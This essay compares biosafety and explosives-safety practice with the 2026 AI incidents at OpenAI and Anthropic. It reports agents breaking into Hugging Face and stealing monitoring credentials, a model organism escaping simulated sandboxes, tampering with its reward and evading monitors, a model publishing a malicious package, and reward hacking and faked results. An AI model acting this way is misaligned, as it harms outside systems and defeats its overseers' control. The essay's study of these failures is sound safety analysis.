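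The policy does not apply to most purely computational research, and it only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they issue it and the new review system exists.

### Mirror bacteria

Some scientists think mirror bacteria would be too dangerous to create in any laboratory. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds proteins from left-handed parts and DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, and a future laboratory might assemble a whole bacterium from them. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that nobody should do this unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe. Some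 of these 38 scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. Many of the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not affect mirror bacteria. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

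The group found containment inadequate. Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, much as they disabled K-12, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard. Accidents also happen in high-containment laboratories. Even if the bacteria never escaped, other people could copy the method or remove the safeguards, which would be fairly easy once a working strain existed. Nobody could spread mirror antibiotics or resistant crops through the world's ecosystems fast enough to stop an outbreak. The group also saw only limited benefits in making the bacteria, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.

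Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist, thinks it is too early to restrict the basic research. Zhu's group has been trying to build a mirror-image ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) since 2016. It took the group nearly four years to make one mirror-image protein fragment of about 470 units, and a living bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Zhu (2025) proposes using the first such cell as a checkpoint, after which governments would still have time to write rules before anyone could make a mirror version.

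In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of adapting the rules as the science develops, because there are few reliable warning signs. They argue that containment and defence might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. Zhu's checkpoint would work only if the remaining steps took longer than agreeing on and enforcing the rules. One speaker at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) suggested setting the limit earlier, at the creation of a mirror ribosome. That limit would rule out the project Zhu's group is working on.

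Stand-ins could settle part of the dispute. Experiments that don't require a living mirror organism show that mirror-image proteins do not reliably trigger antibody production. Zhu points out that a whole bacterium would also contain sugar-based molecules whose handedness is less uniform, so it might provoke a stronger immune response than the proteins alone. Researchers could test those molecules too without making anything that reproduces.

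The U.S. Government counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which settles the matter for federally funded scientists for now.

### Models that researchers train to misbehave

AI researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately given a harmful trait, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies biologists study. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models that learned reward hacking during training also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI followed this up outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They published their code and some of their checkpoints so that others could study the models.

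In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment testing whether flawed training could have contributed to that summer's incidents. Its researchers trained an Opus-class model, which is less capable than the company's Mythos class, on 80 RL environments (tasks with their accompanying software and scoring). All 80 were real environments that had failed quality control. Models had cheated in some during actual training runs, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the others.

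The researchers then placed the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the incidents at OpenAI and AISI. For every tool call, another language model wrote the result that a real computer might have returned. The trained model could therefore attempt attacks with no real system present.

The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, both internal and external. It would also tamper with the program that calculated its reward and give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

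Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its publicly available models. None misbehaved to the same degree as the trained model. The earlier version is the better comparison, because the public models differ from the trained one in many other ways. Some of the change could still have come from additional RL of any kind. Training a copy on 80 sound environments would help separate that effect from the effect of cheating.

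The experiment supports the idea that cheating in training can lead to much more serious misconduct, but it doesn't show how much cheating is enough. In April 2026, before the experiment, Anthropic had temporarily frozen changes to its production environments and flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Ordinary models had therefore been exposed to some of the same flaws, but in a smaller share of their training. Toxicologists face a similar question when a large dose of a chemical harms an animal and they want to know what a small dose does to people. AI researchers could test this by training several copies of a model with different shares of flawed tasks.

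### Whether simulated attacks predict real ones

A simulated tool makes an experiment safer but provides less evidence. The simulator determines whether an attack works, so the test mainly measures what a model will try. Suppose a model attempts a break-in in 20% of simulated runs, and 5% of its attempts succeed in a separate test on disposable computers. If both rates held in real use, about 1% of runs would end in a break-in, but the simulation provides only the 20% figure.

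Even that number could be too high or too low. A model that recognises a simulation might behave well because it suspects a test, or attack more freely because it thinks no one can be hurt. Some newer Claude models may have done the latter in Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident.

Simulated tests have also missed real problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as its 2026 incidents did. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a badly configured hacking challenge with no permitted solution. In other work, Anthropic had made substantial progress on an earlier set of blackmail tests but still found concerning behaviour when it explored a broad range of simulated deployments. Good results in one scenario are therefore limited evidence of how a model will behave in another.

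Dangerous abilities don't always grow smoothly as models get larger. Studies of small models are therefore probably more useful for testing explanations, such as whether fixing flawed tasks reduces misconduct, than for estimating how often a larger model will misbehave.

Researchers can find out what a stand-in fails to reveal by making it more realistic in one respect at a time. The polyoma team compared swallowed bacteria, injected bacteria and purified DNA, which showed where the protection came from. AI researchers could give a model organism simulated tools first and then real tools on isolated computers that contain nothing valuable. If the model behaved differently with the real tools, they would know not to rely on the simulation alone.

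### The dispute over gain-of-function research in AI

Critics of model organisms compare them to enhanced viruses. A laboratory that makes a new pathogen may create a danger that would not otherwise exist, and could release the pathogen by accident. Researchers who train a capable model to deceive people or attack computers seem to take a similar risk. Their methods could also help someone who wants such a model for purposes other than research.

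Defenders reply that AI companies are already building more capable models every few months and may produce misaligned ones by accident. If companies were constantly releasing new pathogens, virologists would have a strong reason to make samples and study them first. Developers also need misbehaving models to test their defences, because they can't measure how well a monitor catches deception without a model they know to be deceptive.

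How far this reply succeeds depends on whether the hazard would appear anyway and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

| Hazard created for study | Could it appear without the experiment? | Is there a safer substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu that spreads through the air | Possibly, through natural evolution | In part, such as work on weakened viruses |
| Mirror bacteria | Only if someone else builds them | For many questions, mirror molecules |
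| A model trained on 80 flawed environments | Yes, since real training contained such flaws | In part, such as work on smaller models |

The case for Anthropic's experiment is fairly strong because it concentrated flaws that the company's own training had produced. The same argument would not justify training a model to be cruel, for example, if no developer was likely to create that trait by accident. That experiment would be closer to making mirror bacteria, which evolution can't produce. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria believe nobody is actively trying to make them now, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, so refusing to make them can keep the hazard from existing.

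AI companies also have more influence over their hazard than virologists have over wild flu, which mutates regardless of what virologists do. A company that says dangerous models are coming anyway may be the one that trains them. Its argument is more convincing if it would still hold after the company slowed down or fixed its own training.

Even a justified experiment doesn't necessarily need the strongest model available. A weak model that tends to attack computers could do little damage if it escaped, so researchers can reasonably share its weights. A frontier model with the same tendency would need a secure sandbox and protection against theft. Researchers could start with the weakest model that shows the trait and move to a stronger one only for questions they can't answer with the weaker one, such as whether a monitor can catch a model that is better at hiding its actions than any earlier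 one.

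## Failures that cannot be undone

Starting with the weakest suitable model limits the damage if the model escapes. Researchers also need to know whether anyone could repair that damage, and in this respect failures differ in three ways.

After a reversible failure, people can restore what they had before, as when a chemist discards a spoilt batch and makes another. A bounded failure does permanent harm and then ends by itself. The explosion at T2 Laboratories, for example, could not spread to another town. A spreading failure, such as the escape of a virus at Pirbright, does permanent harm that keeps growing until something stops it.

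A bounded failure can still be very large. In 2019, Brucella bacteria escaped from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, reportedly because staff had used expired disinfectant. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan et al., 2023) links 10,528 infections to the plant. Brucellosis rarely passes from person to person, so those infected were unlikely to start a wider epidemic.

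With a disease that does pass between people, the outcome depends on the average number of others each case infects, which epidemiologists call R. The arithmetic is the same as for neutrons in an assembly below criticality. When R is below 1, one escaped infection leads on average to

1 ÷ (1 − R)

cases in total, counting the first. When R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing.

Suppose each case would infect three other people if nobody were protected. If vaccination protects 80% of people, each case infects 0.6 others on average, and an escape causes an average of 2.5 cases in total. If it protects only 60%, each case infects 1.2 others on average, and an escape could start an epidemic. A laboratory can therefore become more dangerous as immunity in the population falls, even if nothing inside the laboratory changes. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in a history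 of the disease's eradication, warns that populations will become completely susceptible now that routine vaccination has ended.

### Preparing for an explosion

Test teams can't undo a detonation, so they decide beforehand what it may destroy. With remote firing, as at Los Alamos, an unexpectedly violent explosion wrecks equipment instead of killing people.

Where people have to work close to explosives, engineers can put each job in a blast-resistant cell with strong walls facing the neighbouring rooms and a weak wall or roof facing open ground. In an explosion, the weak side gives way and lets the hot gas out before the pressure can bring down the strong walls. This protects people next door, but probably not anyone inside the cell.

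The weak side is a structure that its designers expect to lose. Some cells at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle American nuclear weapons, have a deep layer of gravel on the roof. If the conventional explosive in a weapon went off, the gravel should fall into the cell and trap most of the plutonium, which could otherwise drift over the surrounding land.

### Smallpox in Birmingham

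High-containment laboratories have to prepare for harm that continues after an accident. They monitor staff health to catch infections early, vaccinate people where a vaccine exists, and isolate anyone who may have caught the disease. Governments can also reduce the number of places that hold the pathogen. A smallpox case in 1978 tested most of these defences.

Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill on 11 August, ten months after the last known natural case of smallpox in the world. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. One doctor prescribed an antibiotic, and a second thought her rash was a reaction to it. Doctors did not diagnose smallpox until 24 August, and she died on 11 September.

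Shooter (1980), in *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, had no doubt that the strain came from the laboratory. The inquiry thought the virus had most probably travelled through a service duct to a small room where Parker often used the telephone, but it could not rule out a visitor who carried the virus on hands or clothes. The university disputed much of this assessment, and magistrates later dismissed a prosecution against it. In its foreword to the report, the government wrote that the way the outbreak happened was unexplained.

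Vaccination had not protected Parker, whose last dose was in 1966. A code agreed in 1973 recommended regular vaccination for everyone who worked in a building with a smallpox laboratory, but the medical school had not pursued this vigorously. Isolation worked much better. Health officials traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's close contacts, and only Parker's mother caught the disease, a mild case from which she recovered.

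In 1966, a photographer who worked in the same studio was probably the first of 73 people to catch a milder form of smallpox. Doctors mistook many early cases for chickenpox or influenza, and the disease had passed through at least four rounds of infection by the time they recognised it. Nobody died, but the outbreak spread much further than the one in 1978, partly because a mild illness is easier to overlook. The inquiry considered the laboratory a likely source of this outbreak too.

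### Fewer places to escape from

The World Health Organization (WHO) was already asking laboratories to give up their smallpox virus. At least 75 held it in 1975, and 18 still did in July 1977. The Birmingham case persuaded several European directors to dispose of their stocks, and by the end of 1983 only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, officially had any.

If each laboratory has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting the virus out in a given year, the chance of at least one escape is about 7% a year with 75 laboratories and about 0.2% with two. The remaining laboratories can also justify more expensive barriers. The laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow spent more than three years building and testing new barriers, and did no research with the live virus during that time.

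The count of two official collections depended on trust. WHO had neither the authority nor the means to verify what countries did with their stocks, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*. People found forgotten virus in California and Tanzania in 1979. In 2014, staff moving a laboratory on the NIH campus in Maryland found more in cold storage. WHO still inspects the two official collections, most recently in November 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to its *Biosafety inspection reports*.

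### SARS and the influenza of 1977

SARS, a severe lung infection, spread internationally in 2003. After health officials had stopped that epidemic, the virus escaped from laboratories in three places within nine months. Blacksell and colleagues give these figures:

| Laboratory | Date | People exposed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | August 2003 | 84 | 1 |
| Taiwan | December 2003 | 74 | 1 |
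| Beijing | April 2004 | 747 | 11 |

CDC's *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source of SARS-CoV Infection* reports that an international panel found the Singapore patient had most likely caught the virus in the laboratory where he worked. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* reports that neither he nor the Taiwan patient infected anyone else, and that both recovered. In Beijing the virus passed through three rounds of infection and killed one person. The number of people infected inside the Beijing laboratory is uncertain. Blacksell and colleagues list two, while *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts four.

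A much larger outbreak may also have begun with research. H1N1 influenza disappeared from people in 1957 and returned in 1977, first in China and the Soviet Union and then worldwide. The 1977 virus closely matched strains from about 1950. Influenza changes continually as it spreads, so a virus that had circulated unnoticed since then should have looked quite different. Many scientists therefore suspect that someone had kept it frozen.

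The H1N1 influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 could have escaped from a laboratory or from a vaccine trial that used insufficiently weakened live virus. It could also have been preserved in nature, but that seems less likely. No direct evidence has settled the dispute. Many older people were immune from earlier infections, so the outbreak mostly affected the young and was fairly mild. But nobody could recall the virus, and its descendants circulated for about three decades.

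### How often laboratories fail

Blacksell and colleagues searched public reports from 2000 to September 2021 and found 309 laboratory infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes, 12 of them beyond the building's containment. They attributed about 69% of the infections to errors in procedure. Half of the infections involved a single type of Salmonella, which causes food poisoning, so most are little help in understanding the rarest and worst accidents.

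*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three extra years probably can't explain such a large increase, so the total must depend heavily on how researchers search and what they count.

Neither total can be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many people worked with pathogens worldwide or how many experiments they did. American figures allow a rough estimate of the infection rate. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread further. In 2010, 10,639 workers had approved access to the most strictly regulated pathogens and toxins. If that number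 was typical of the whole period, about one worker in 6,800 became infected each year.

Eleven infections are too few to show that onward spread is rare. Even if 24% of such infections led to further cases, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 11 did.

Canada requires laboratories to report accidents, and its figures show how much public reports can miss. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine accidents that caused infections in six years, while the worldwide review found only three Canadian infections in nearly 22 years. In 2022 alone, Canadian laboratories reported 40 confirmed exposures and two suspected infections, or 3.8 exposures per 100 active licences, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023). Few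 countries require laboratories to report accidents at all, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

### AI failures of the same kinds

AI developers have already had reversible and bounded failures. The spreading kind is so far mostly a projection.

| Failure | Kind | What people can restore | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model learned bad habits in training | Reversible | An earlier checkpoint | Event, February 2026 |
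| OpenAI's research model attacked outside systems | Bounded | Changed passwords and repaired systems, but not secrecy | Event, July 2026 |
| A Claude model published a malicious package | Bounded | The registry removed it, but not what it had taken | Event, 2026 |
| Outsiders copy a frontier model's weights | Potentially spreading | Nothing, once they have shared copies | Projection |

The first failure happened during RL training of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits.

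Anthropic also changed the training tasks, since the model might have learned the same habits again from the old ones. Going back meant discarding little work because staff noticed the problem early. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company did not detect reward hacking until late in training, when going back would have meant discarding much more.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. These measures stop that model from doing more harm, provided nobody has another copy, but they can't reverse what its agents did. During the incident, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and deleting the dataset would not erase copies that others had made. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones,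 to reach comparable capabilities soon, so restricting one model may not contain the capability for long.

Mythos 5's malicious package was public for about an hour before the software registry's security systems removed it. In that time it ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One of these systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

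The package did not copy itself, so removing it stopped new installations. The outcome also depended on who installed it first, and ordinary developers might have been less well protected. The model was preparing another package when its session timed out. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A company with backups can restore deleted records, but it can't make downloaded data private again.

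Developers who publish a model's weights cannot recall them. Serious harm from someone stealing a frontier model's weights, or from the model copying them out itself, is still a projection. Anthropic includes both among the risks it has to guard against. It found no model copying itself out in the three incidents it disclosed in July.

Stolen weights spread only if someone shares them or a running copy can obtain more computers and copy itself to them. As with a disease, the harm depends on how many further copies each copy leads to, but nobody has a good estimate of that number for a frontier model.

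AI developers can borrow the idea of keeping a pathogen in fewer places. In a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The closest equivalent to vaccination is fixing flaws in outside systems before an escaped model can exploit them.

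### What repetition does to a small risk

Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006. That is about 0.0043% per run, or one in 23,500, which sounds reassuring until a developer repeats the test many thousands of times. If each run has the same independent chance p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.0043% and n at 100,000, the result is about 99%.

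The runs were not independent, however. Four of the six used the same scenario, and all six depended on internet access that should have been closed. If affected runs always came in groups of four, at the same average rate, there would be about one group in 100,000 runs. The chance of at least one group would fall to about 65%, but each failure would mean four break-ins instead of one.

Because failures can share a cause, the average failure rate is also a poor guide to the next batch of tests. Closing the connection would have removed this danger from every run. Repeating the scenario behind those four runs thousands more times could have raised the rate far above 0.0043%.

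Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which brought the count to seven runs. The seventh run was not part of the original group of 141,006, so dividing seven by that number would be wrong. Using the 481 million transcripts in the later, wider scan as the denominator would greatly understate the risk, because many of them came from work unrelated to hacking.

Failures that spread need to be much rarer. To keep the chance of even one below 1% over 100,000 independent runs, the risk per run has to be below about one in 10 million. Testers would need about 30 million runs without a failure to be 95% confident of that. Removing the means of failure is more practical, for example by keeping model weights on machines that the agents cannot reach.

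### Whether the worst failure must be survivable

These figures support an argument that trial and error is acceptable only where the worst failure is survivable, because people learn from a mistake only if they can still correct it. Some experiments could fail in a way that nobody could correct, and repeating them makes even an unlikely failure probable eventually. Researchers therefore need strong evidence of safety before they start such experiments.

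For a failure to count as survivable, the people exposed to it must survive, as well as the industry. Chemical manufacturers could learn from the explosion at T2, but it killed four people. Explosives teams protect people by keeping them out of range, so survivability depends partly on design.

The argument also requires people to recognise in advance which experiments could end so badly. T2's owners probably did not know about the reaction that destroyed their plant. But almost any experiment could lead to disaster through some imaginable chain of events, and a rule that counted them all would stop most research. It makes more sense to count only experiments where harm could plausibly spread and there is no dependable way to stop it. Mirror bacteria meet that test fairly clearly. An AI evaluation may not if the agents have few permissions and cannot reach any model weights, but the case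 is stronger for a highly capable model that could obtain its own weights.

One reply is that people may die while a useful discovery is delayed. Suppose an experiment would save 1,000 lives a month but has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people, and six months of safety work would halve that chance. The delay would lead to 6,000 deaths that the experiment could have prevented, but the safety work would save 50,000 lives on average. If the worst accident could kill only 100 people, the same work would save half a life on average, and the delay would still lead to 6,000 deaths. The reply is therefore strong when the harm from a failure is limited, but much weaker when the harm can spread, unless the risk is extremely small or the delay does little to reduce it.

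The Birmingham laboratory illustrates this trade-off. It had no airlock or shower, but government advisers approved it in 1976, partly because it diagnosed suspected smallpox for a large region. They also trusted its experienced director and its safety procedures. Shooter later concluded that human skill should not replace physical barriers. The plan to end the work in late 1978 created another danger, because staff hurried to examine 22 additional strains before then. The inquiry believed one of these strains had infected Parker. An AI developer facing a pause could also be tempted to rush its remaining experiments.

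Another reply is that small failures give warning of large ones, and such warnings can improve safety. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", and its disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find incidents that nobody there had noticed. The Birmingham smallpox outbreak led other laboratories to give up their stocks of the virus.

But people also miss warnings or respond too weakly. Shooter found no evidence that the university held a formal inquiry into how the photographer caught smallpox in 1966. An escape from a London laboratory in 1973 led to two deaths and new safety recommendations, but the Birmingham case followed five years later. The Beijing SARS outbreak happened despite the earlier infections in Singapore and Taiwan. About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity.

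## Who can stop an experiment, and how laboratories learn from near misses

A warning prevents an accident only if someone who notices it can stop the work, and prevents later ones only if the people who run later experiments hear about it. Laboratories try to arrange both in advance. They write procedures, have people outside the team review a hazardous job before it starts, and require new approval if the plan changes. Many let anyone on site stop the work. Federal rules, for example, give workers at Department of Energy sites the right to do so when they discover an imminent danger.

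Laboratories also record near misses, which are events that could have hurt someone but didn't. Between 2007 and the 2010 explosion at Texas Tech, the same two professors' laboratories had two near misses with similar causes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011) says people missed the lessons at the time. The board recommended a reporting system to share such lessons with every laboratory in the university.

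Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. Suppose a laboratory has 10 safety lapses a year and one lapse in 50 injures someone. It will have an injury about once every five years, but it will record about 10 near misses in the first year.

The board also advised that safety staff report directly to a university official with authority over the laboratories. Without that official's support, safety staff may be unable to enforce the rules.

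### The launch-pad disaster of 1960

On 24 October 1960, a Soviet R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad at the range now called Baikonur, with about 250 people nearby. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), which draws on a history by the rocket designer Boris Chertok, reports that the first launch was originally due in July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted it done by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. He also chaired the commission that oversaw the tests.

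Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October. Everyone who wasn't needed should then have left, but Nedelin, the chief designer Mikhail Yangel and about 150 others stayed. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, neither the general in charge of the range nor the officer responsible for the R-16 tests felt able to enforce the rule in front of Nedelin, their superior.

The managers soon had reasons to stop. The missile was leaking more than 140 drops of fuel a minute, which they judged acceptable. A faulty control panel then broke the wrong set of seals, and after that the missile could stay fuelled for no more than two days. The general later said his team had proposed draining it and taking it off the pad, but the managers refused. Nobody had prepared a procedure for draining the missile, and draining it would have made it unusable for another attempt.

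The next day, technicians ran tests and launch preparations at the same time. After another delay, Nedelin left the observation post 800 metres from the missile and sat within 20 metres of it. The tests had left a switch in the wrong position. When the crew reset it, with the missile's batteries already on, the second-stage engine started and its flame burst the fuel tank below. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with colleagues, two of whom reportedly hoped to talk him into postponing the launch.

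The death toll is uncertain. An official list from that week gives 74 people killed on the pad. RussianSpaceWeb adds 16 who died later from their injuries and two soldiers found outside the site, for a total of 92. A state commission in 1994 counted 78: the same 74 deaths at the site, but only four later ones. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* gives a range of 60 to 150.

The official investigation blamed the design of the control system and managers who were too confident to analyse their decisions thoroughly. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the main factor was a flaw in safety management that came from cultural and political values. These explanations are compatible. An electrical fault started the engine, but so many people died because they were standing beside a fuelled missile.

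The rush also gained little, since the R-16 still first flew about five months ahead of the original target, on 2 February 1961, even though the explosion had killed many of the people working on it. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the official press did not describe the accident until 1989. This secrecy kept most engineers elsewhere from learning what had gone wrong for almost three decades.

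### Three safety bodies compared

American institutions use several kinds of outside check on hazardous work.

| | Defence explosives safety board | Institutional biosafety committee | Chemical Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The heads of the military departments | The institution doing the research | The president, with Senate approval |
| When it mainly acts | Before the work | Before and during the work | After an accident |
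| What it can compel | Safety standards, quantity limits and site plans | Changes to a research plan | Nothing; it makes recommendations |
| What it publishes | Standards and guidance | Minutes, on request | Investigation reports |

Congress created the explosives board after a naval depot exploded in 1926. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 172. Explosive safety board*, the board's chair and voting members are military officers. It sets minimum requirements for the whole Defense Department, according to the Department of Defense's *Revision of the DoD 6055.09-STD* (2008). When the board approves equipment that processes munitions, it reviews the test data and sets the maximum amount of explosive allowed in the system at any moment, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (2015). Each location that uses the equipment for military munitions also needs its own plan for safe distances.

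A biosafety committee reviews research at a single institution. The NIH rules quoted by the University of Kansas Medical Center require at least five members, two of whom must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. At William & Mary, the committee can't conduct business unless at least one outside member is present. Under Tennessee Tech's *IBC Charter* (2026), the university president appoints the members, who can recommend discipline for people who break the rules and must report serious violations and accidents to the NIH.

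NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) says the minutes should show both the public and the agency that the committee is doing its job. NIH has since drafted a broader biosafety policy and took comments on it until 19 October 2026. NIH's *Draft IBC Meeting Minutes Template* (2026) keeps public access to information as a principle of the new system.

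The Chemical Safety Board is the most independent of these bodies but has the least power. It can't fine companies or order them to change anything, which may help it learn what happened, because witnesses have less to fear. The explosives board has power over military sites, but its voting members come from the services it oversees.

AI developers have built internal versions of these checks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for dangerous models. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The group resembles a biosafety committee, but it lacks the two outside members, and no rule entitles the public to its minutes.

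### The alert of 27 June 2026

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using a shared service to post messages to each other and to move through the network. OpenAI says the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Eleven days later, agents in the resumed tests reached the internet, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face.

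The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. The alert may not have seemed alarming, because activity that looks like hacking is normal in a test of hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet a month earlier. Someone who knew about both events would have had a much stronger reason to stop the evaluation, and a shared record of near misses could have helped staff connect them.

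OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that responding may require specialists from several teams. It is writing a protocol to specify which behaviours must be escalated, which teams must take part, and who may pause an activity or approve restarting it.

OpenAI has also changed what happens when staff are unsure. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had decided to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule the company has since adopted, a critical alert leads to a pause unless the safety, security and research teams can show in time that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

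The 30-minute rule could have made a difference on 19 July. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the evaluation runs until 17:37. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to begin reading 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and gained control of the machine beneath their container at 15:59. If the rule had applied to that alert, staff would have had to clear it or pause the activity by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the secrets. The benefit depends on someone grading the alert as critical and on the pause reaching all the agents involved.

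The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Developers therefore have to protect their alarms from the agents they are testing, because an agent might otherwise turn one off before it sounds.

A rule like this will sometimes stop harmless work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports experts' estimates that the computing power used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million. Suppose pausing an evaluation costs $100,000. Even at the lower estimate, pausing at every alert would pay for itself if one pause in 40 prevented such an investigation. This calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face.

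Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, but OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing those models use. The overall increase would be 10% if they used half of the total and 2% if they used a tenth.

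### OpenAI's pauses

After discovering the break-in, OpenAI stopped the evaluation and paused any model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored them one workload at a time.

The company also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

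OpenAI's other reason was Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that the model had critical cybersecurity abilities. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, with priority given to safety research. OpenAI began releasing the model about a month later, according to Fortune (2026).

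These pauses had some features of laboratory hold points. Staff stopped work, changed the conditions and restarted workloads separately. But the company decided when each pause began, what would end it and how much evidence to publish.

### Anthropic's month-long freeze

In April 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month.

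Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It says a person had to judge each environment its monitors flagged, and problems were appearing faster than it could fix them. For example, if monitors flagged 200 environments a week and reviewers could properly examine 150, 500 would be waiting after ten weeks.

Anthropic had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic traced the mistake to configuration errors.

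During the freeze, the responsible teams tested and repaired the environments while other staff rebuilt the review process. More than 10% of the environments in use had been flagged, and each of these had to pass a new certification after repair before it could return to training.

Despite the freeze, some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. As with OpenAI's decision on 27 June, the automated monitor worked, but people let the activity continue. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A developer could also require a second reviewer to agree to any dismissal, and later check a random sample of dismissed flags to see how many were correct.

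Anthropic paused more work after its own incidents became known in July. It stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some of those environments still needed manual review.

The earlier security work had not covered the place where the incidents happened. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but the largest gap was in tests run by outside partners.

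### Who investigates a failure at an AI company

METR wants AI companies to log serious misbehaviour by agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. It also wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already published a report in May 2026 on 44 incidents at major developers, including attempts by agents to escape sandboxes, fake results and hide what they had done.

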